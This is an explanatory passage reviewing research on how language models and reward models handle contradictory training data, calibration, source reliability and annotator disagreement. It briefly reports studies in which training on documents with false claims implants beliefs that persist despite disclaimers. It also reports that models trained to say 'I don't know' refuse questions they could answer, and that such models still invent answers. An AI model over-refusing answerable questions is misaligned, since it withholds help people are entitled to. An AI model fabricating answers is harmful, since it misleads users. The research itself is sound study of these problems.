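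An input can also be unfamiliar in one respect and familiar in another. Wang, Dong and colleagues (*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, 2025) studied this with language models trained on biographies of invented people. A person's surname determined attributes such as their university with probability ρ, and otherwise the attributes were random. When ρ was 0, several methods, including measures of the model's confidence, could distinguish questions about people in the training data from questions about strangers. When ρ was 0.9, most of these methods worked poorly, because the model could answer confidently about a stranger with a familiar surname.

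Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. The models gave this answer less often when surnames were more strongly linked to attributes. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million.

A confident answer about a stranger can be well calibrated. If 90% of new people with a certain surname attended the same university, a 90% forecast is correct, even though the model has no other information about the individual. The forecast becomes wrong if the link between surname and university changes. Wang and colleagues' theorem describes a similar situation. In their model, labels agree 99% of the time in some regions of the input space and are coin flips in the rest. Under certain conditions, a kernel method that fits every training label still makes predictions on new inputs that approach the true averages in both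 kinds of region. A confidence threshold then flags new inputs in the coin-flip regions but not in the others. The theorem therefore shows that confidence cannot reveal whether a model has seen a particular case, but it does not show that the confidence is misplaced.

Tests on real questions come closer to showing misplaced confidence. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and three other models factual questions, and measured how often the names in each question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more consistently. In the two smaller models, signals such as confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and most of these signals did barely better than chance for the names that appeared together most often.

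## Language models trained on contradictory text and judgments

Language models also learn from conflicting labels. They learn to predict each next token in their training text, again by minimising log loss. Suppose 1,000 documents state the height of a mountain, and 700 give one figure and 300 another. The words leading up to the figure are then a disputed feature, and the best forecasts are 70% and 30%, as they were for planes and birds.

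Such conflicts are common. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions return conflicting evidence on Google. Other conflicts disappear once the context is clear. "What is the occupation of George Washington?" has one right answer for the US president and another for a jazz trombonist born in 1907, and a model can use the dates in a document to distinguish them. Likewise, if the 300 documents all cite the same old atlas, a model can lower its loss by predicting the atlas's figure only when the text mentions the atlas. When nothing in a prompt indicates the source, the best forecasts are still 70% and 30%.

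None of this favours the truth. If the 700 documents had the wrong height, the ideal predictor would still give it 70%.

### Correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers

Training might favour correct answers even though the loss does not reward correctness. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training Transformers from scratch on contradictory mathematics. The main training set had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, such as a step that ends in 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the errors followed a consistent false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

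The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution, which exaggerates any preference for the truth. Suppose that a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and that the model has not memorised which one appeared in training. It might give the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer then beats any single wrong answer by ten to one, although the model gives correct and incorrect solutions the same total probability. Krestnikov therefore adds up every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

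share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers)

A model that reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%, however many wrong answers are possible. The problems here had an average of 12 possible wrong answers each. The table compares the measures. Its last column covers only problems whose two solutions have the same length, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability.

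| Weights in the model | Random errors: share against all wrong answers | Random errors: share against the one in the training set | Random errors: comparisons won by the correct answer | False rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

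With 86 million weights, the network assigned correct solutions 59% of the probability when they were compared with random errors, 9 points above the neutral value. Comparing them only with the error in the training set would have suggested an advantage of almost 28 points. Training on a second dataset, made with a different generator, gave 59.4%. The ideal predictor would score 50% here too, so the extra 9 points come from how the network learns, not from what minimizes the loss.

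The low scores of the smaller models do not show that they favoured errors, because small models also give some probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training. On a related training set with no errors, the correct answers' share was 99.7% for the largest of these models but 64.1% for the smallest. A small preference for correct answers could therefore go unnoticed in the smaller models. In the second training set, this preference was visible in models with 12 million weights or more.

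Models of any size showed no preference for the truth over the consistent false rule. Which solution they favoured depended on how common each was. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it favoured the false solution in 90%. Random errors were less harmful, even when they outnumbered the correct solutions. With four random errors for each correct solution, the correct solutions held 36.1%, above the neutral value of 20%.

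One false rule, which added a constant to the first product and left the rest of the solution correct, was an exception. Against this rule, the correct answers' share was 55.6% in a model with 86 million weights. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is unclear which properties of a false rule matter.

Whether training errors are random or follow a consistent false rule makes a larger difference when a model has to write an answer. Krestnikov had the models choose the most probable token at each step, which helps a correct answer when there are many wrong alternatives and each is unlikely. At 86 million weights, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule.

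### When the model can predict the error

In a further experiment, Krestnikov tested a distinguishing feature directly by training models of 418 million to 3.08 billion weights on 500,000 texts, about half of them correct. Each wrong text contained one of about 17 possible errors. In one condition, the error was chosen at random. In another, the error was to add one of ten amounts to the product, chosen from a fixed table by the last digit of a number in the problem.

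The digit determines which error a problem gets, but not whether a given text is correct, so a model that learns the pattern can predict the wrong answer as well as the right one. In both conditions, an ideal model would assign about 50% of the probability to correct answers. It would spread the other half over many wrong answers when errors are random, but put it all on one wrong answer under the digit rule. The table gives the correct answers' share on new problems.

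| How the training set chose the error | 418 million | 474 million | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers in the problem | 56.1% | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| One false rule for every problem | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| From one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| No errors in training | 97.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% |

Making the error learnable moved the share from about 5 points above the neutral value to about 7 below it. When a fixed rule chose the error based on all the numbers in the problem, the models failed to learn the pattern, and the results were like those for random errors. Rules based on two or three digits were harder to learn than the one-digit rule and gave intermediate shares of 48% to 49%.

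At 474 million weights, the correct answer still had nearly twice the probability of the error that the digit selected, so the result does not show that models came to favour the false answer. Together with the share of 43%, this implies that about a quarter of the probability went to the selected error and about a third to errors that the digit ruled out, so the models had learned the pattern only partly. They may also have been less sure of the correct arithmetic, since the two training sets contained different problems. Krestnikov notes that these explanations cannot be distinguished from the saved results.

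In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov explained the preference for correct answers by compression, arguing that a false system gets less probability if it takes longer to describe. Two experiments seemed to support this, but only under the old measures. In the first, going from one false rule to two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the share of comparisons won by the correct answer from 47% to 79%, but its share against all wrong answers stayed at 48%. In the second, the false rule used a table of constants. Lengthening the table from 1 constant to 64 raised the correct answer's share against the error in the training set from 55.6% to 71.8%, but lowered its share against all possible errors from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the explanation and now treats compression only as the motivation for the experiments.

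### Calibration over meanings

Nobody has counted the contradictions in the text that large language models train on, so researchers test whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy. The probability of a single token is not enough to measure confidence in an answer, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They then checked whether the most common answers were right as often as the model's confidence in them implied.

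Their explanation extends the local optimality argument for classifiers. If a model is overconfident, lowering the probability of every wording of its leading answer would reduce the loss. Training should therefore have already made this change if it is easy to learn.

The difficulty is that a language model has to make the change one token at a time. Let g be the probability that a response will end up giving the leading answer, once a particular token has been added. To multiply the odds of that answer by c, the model must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

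1 + (c − 1) × g

and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In the invented example below, the model lowers its confidence in Paris from 70% to 60%, which requires c = 0.64.

| First word | Original probability | g | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 50% | 100% | 0.64 | 43% |
| The | 40% | 50% | 0.82 | 44% |
| Rome | 10% | 0% | 1 | 13% |

To make the adjustment, the model needs g before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict calibration where a model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it cannot identify the correct one. They prove that the link between calibration and local optimality carries over to language models, and that the adjustment is simple once g is available. They assume that training finds every easy improvement.

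More than 650 experiments tested the prediction on models with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion weights, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Larger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others.

Calibration was much worse on mathematics when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A model usually cannot predict its final answer before reasoning, so the theory does not apply. Base models were underconfident in this setting. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual responses gave a different one.

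Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question. Models whose answer distributions the add-on predicted well also tended to be better calibrated.

Later training often made models overconfident. In one family of models with 7 billion weights, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version further trained by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of responses that people prefer, was clearly less well calibrated. Rewards do not necessarily favour calibrated probabilities. If each correct answer receives one point, always giving the most likely answer produces the highest expected score.

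Researchers are still working on the problem. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tests its corrections on four open models that had been through this kind of preference training, chosen because they were notably poorly calibrated. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) supplements the reward for correct answers with one that encourages agreement among sampled answers only when they are correct.

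The theory covers only questions whose correct answers follow the same distribution as the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues give TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a case where the theory may fail. If most documents repeat a misconception, a model that matches how often each answer appears in them will be confident in the wrong answer.

### Sources as distinguishing features

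A model could do better on contradictory text if it learned which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this using the names of 4,000 famous people, most of which they replaced with random aliases. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on questions about the aliases and on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the second never did.

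The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions, and tested it on questions about those aliases. It answered more accurately when the definition had the reliable tag. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce both equally well but used the reliably tagged ones more, although nothing in this second stage rewarded it for doing so.

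Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage changed how gradients combine. After it, the gradient for a definition with the reliable tag aligned more closely with the gradients for questions about the same alias, so learning the definition also improved the answers. The effect weakened with larger batches and effectively disappeared when each step used almost the whole training set, but general performance also fell, so this is not clear evidence for the explanation.

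The model also over-relied on the tags. When a tag indicated reliability 95% of the time, the model's use of a definition depended more on the tag than on whether the definition agreed with the training answers. A source tag can thus act as a shortcut that leads the model to accept a usually reliable source's mistakes. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights. For unexplained reasons, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one.

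Ordinary training text contains similar clues, such as web addresses. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that placing a document's web domain before its text makes training more efficient. One proposed reason is that models learn to prioritise useful sources. But labels describing a document's topic worked about as well, so the improvement may instead come from grouping similar documents.

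Even explicitly labelling a claim as false in the training data may do little to stop a model from treating it as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on documents containing false claims, some with a disclaimer that identified the false parts. When asked, the models easily recognised these documents as false, but after training on them, they still tended to treat the claims as true. The disclaimers clearly weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. The training loss allows this result because, if a claim always appears with a disclaimer in training, the data do not determine what the model should predict when the disclaimer is missing.

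### Conflicting sources in a prompt

Many systems retrieve documents and place them in the prompt, where the model can compare their sources directly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. They measured how naming the sources changed the probability of each answer. The sources were invented too, so the models could not draw on what they had learned about real newspapers or agencies. Overall, government sources ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users.

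Repetition could reverse this order. The researchers set one government source against social media posts that contradicted it:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 34 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6 points |

The models responded mostly to the second copy from the same user, although only the second user is new evidence. Instructions to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original order.

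Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model to give the same probabilities with and without repeated tables, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed claim, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

A model may also identify the more reliable source without using that judgment in its answer. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models a question whose answer appeared only in an untrustworthy document, such as fan fiction, and told them to ignore such sources and say they didn't know. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the document's answer almost every time. Yet all of them could say which sources were more reliable when asked, and models that reasoned before answering acted on this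 more consistently. Models also did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may not apply to newer ones.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that attributes altered answers to real news sites with known reliability ratings. It is designed to distinguish models that misjudge a site's reliability from models that judge it correctly but use that judgment too little.

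### Reward models and human disagreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. The most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the difference between two scores as the logit of the probability that someone prefers response A to response B. If 70 of 100 people choose A, the best difference is 0.85, the logit of 0.7. But developers often keep only the majority's choice. The pair then looks like a unanimous decision, and training keeps increasing the difference.

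In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of responses. Annotators clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In a sample they checked by hand, response length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, while errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore reflected differences in taste or in how people understood the request, so removing it as noise discards information.

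The reward models did not reflect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well score differences separated disputed pairs from agreed ones. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where chance is 0.5. Training on every annotation instead of the majority's choice did not help. In one dataset, it made the model less confident even where people agreed, lowering the average probability for the favoured response on those pairs from 79% to 67%.

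A single score per response cannot represent disagreement. Equal scores could mean that everyone finds two responses equally good, or that half of the annotators strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a mean and a spread for each response's score. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a bell curve. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference.

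If the mean difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will report a tie and 0.3% will report a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it predicts that 20% will report a tie and 45% will report a strong preference, with the strong preferences split equally between the two responses.

This model had an AUROC of 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, and was as accurate as ordinary reward models at predicting which response people preferred. A version that predicted the full distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on the second dataset but was slightly less accurate. These models detect some disagreement but miss much of it. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks the pairs, so it does not show whether the predicted proportions are right.

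A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't show when opinions fall into separate groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a method that can predict distributions with several peaks, and reports that these appear more often for responses on which human raters disagree more.

Learning or checking these proportions takes many judgments. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the target as the fraction p of a population that prefers one response, and gives the variance of an estimate from m annotators as p(1 − p)/m. If the true fraction is 70%, an estimate from four annotators is typically off by 23 percentage points, and one from 100 annotators by 4.6. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses training labels estimated from several annotators per comparison, so the labels contain this kind of error.

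A model can predict probabilities better overall and still fail to identify the contested cases. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,553 online comments, each rated by five people for the severity of cyberbullying. A model trained on the distribution of ratings predicted that distribution better than every comparison model when all were calibrated the same way. Yet the spread of the predicted ratings was barely correlated with the spread of the human ones (0.12). The error rate was 1.9 times as high on contested comments as on clear ones.

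Language models used as judges can have the same weakness. On one dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge chose a winner in 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed about and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed about. Systems that ask for clarification or refuse doubtful requests can lose such comparisons even when people are divided about which response is better.

### Guessing or answering "I don't know"

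Fine-tuning can also include questions whose answers the model cannot work out. Suppose the examples include questions about the birthplaces of people who never appeared in the model's earlier training text. The model has no feature that distinguishes one of these people from another, so if 40% of those in the examples were born in London, the best prediction for any unfamiliar person is a 40% probability of London. If the examples instead label all these questions "I don't know", that becomes the best answer.

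Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. Similarly, earlier work found that image classifiers move towards a constant answer on unfamiliar pictures, but with language models, developers can choose what that answer will be.

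The same applies to reward models, which may have to score claims about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues found that inaccurate scores for such claims can undermine training for factual accuracy. Controlling these errors made the training more effective for writing biographies and plot summaries.

To use "I don't know" selectively, developers must work out which questions are unfamiliar to a given model. *KARL* (2026) describes a common method, R-Tuning, which samples several answers to each question and relabels the question "I don't know" if the answers are too inconsistent. Developers have to make the labels separately for each model because models differ in what they have learned. The cut-off for inconsistency also discards information, because a question the model would get right 45% of the time may receive the same label as one it would get right 5% of the time.

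Models trained this way often refuse questions they could have answered, and the training transfers poorly to new subjects. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models can also still invent answers. It chooses fine-tuning labels based on the model's internal states, to reduce both unnecessary refusals and invented answers.
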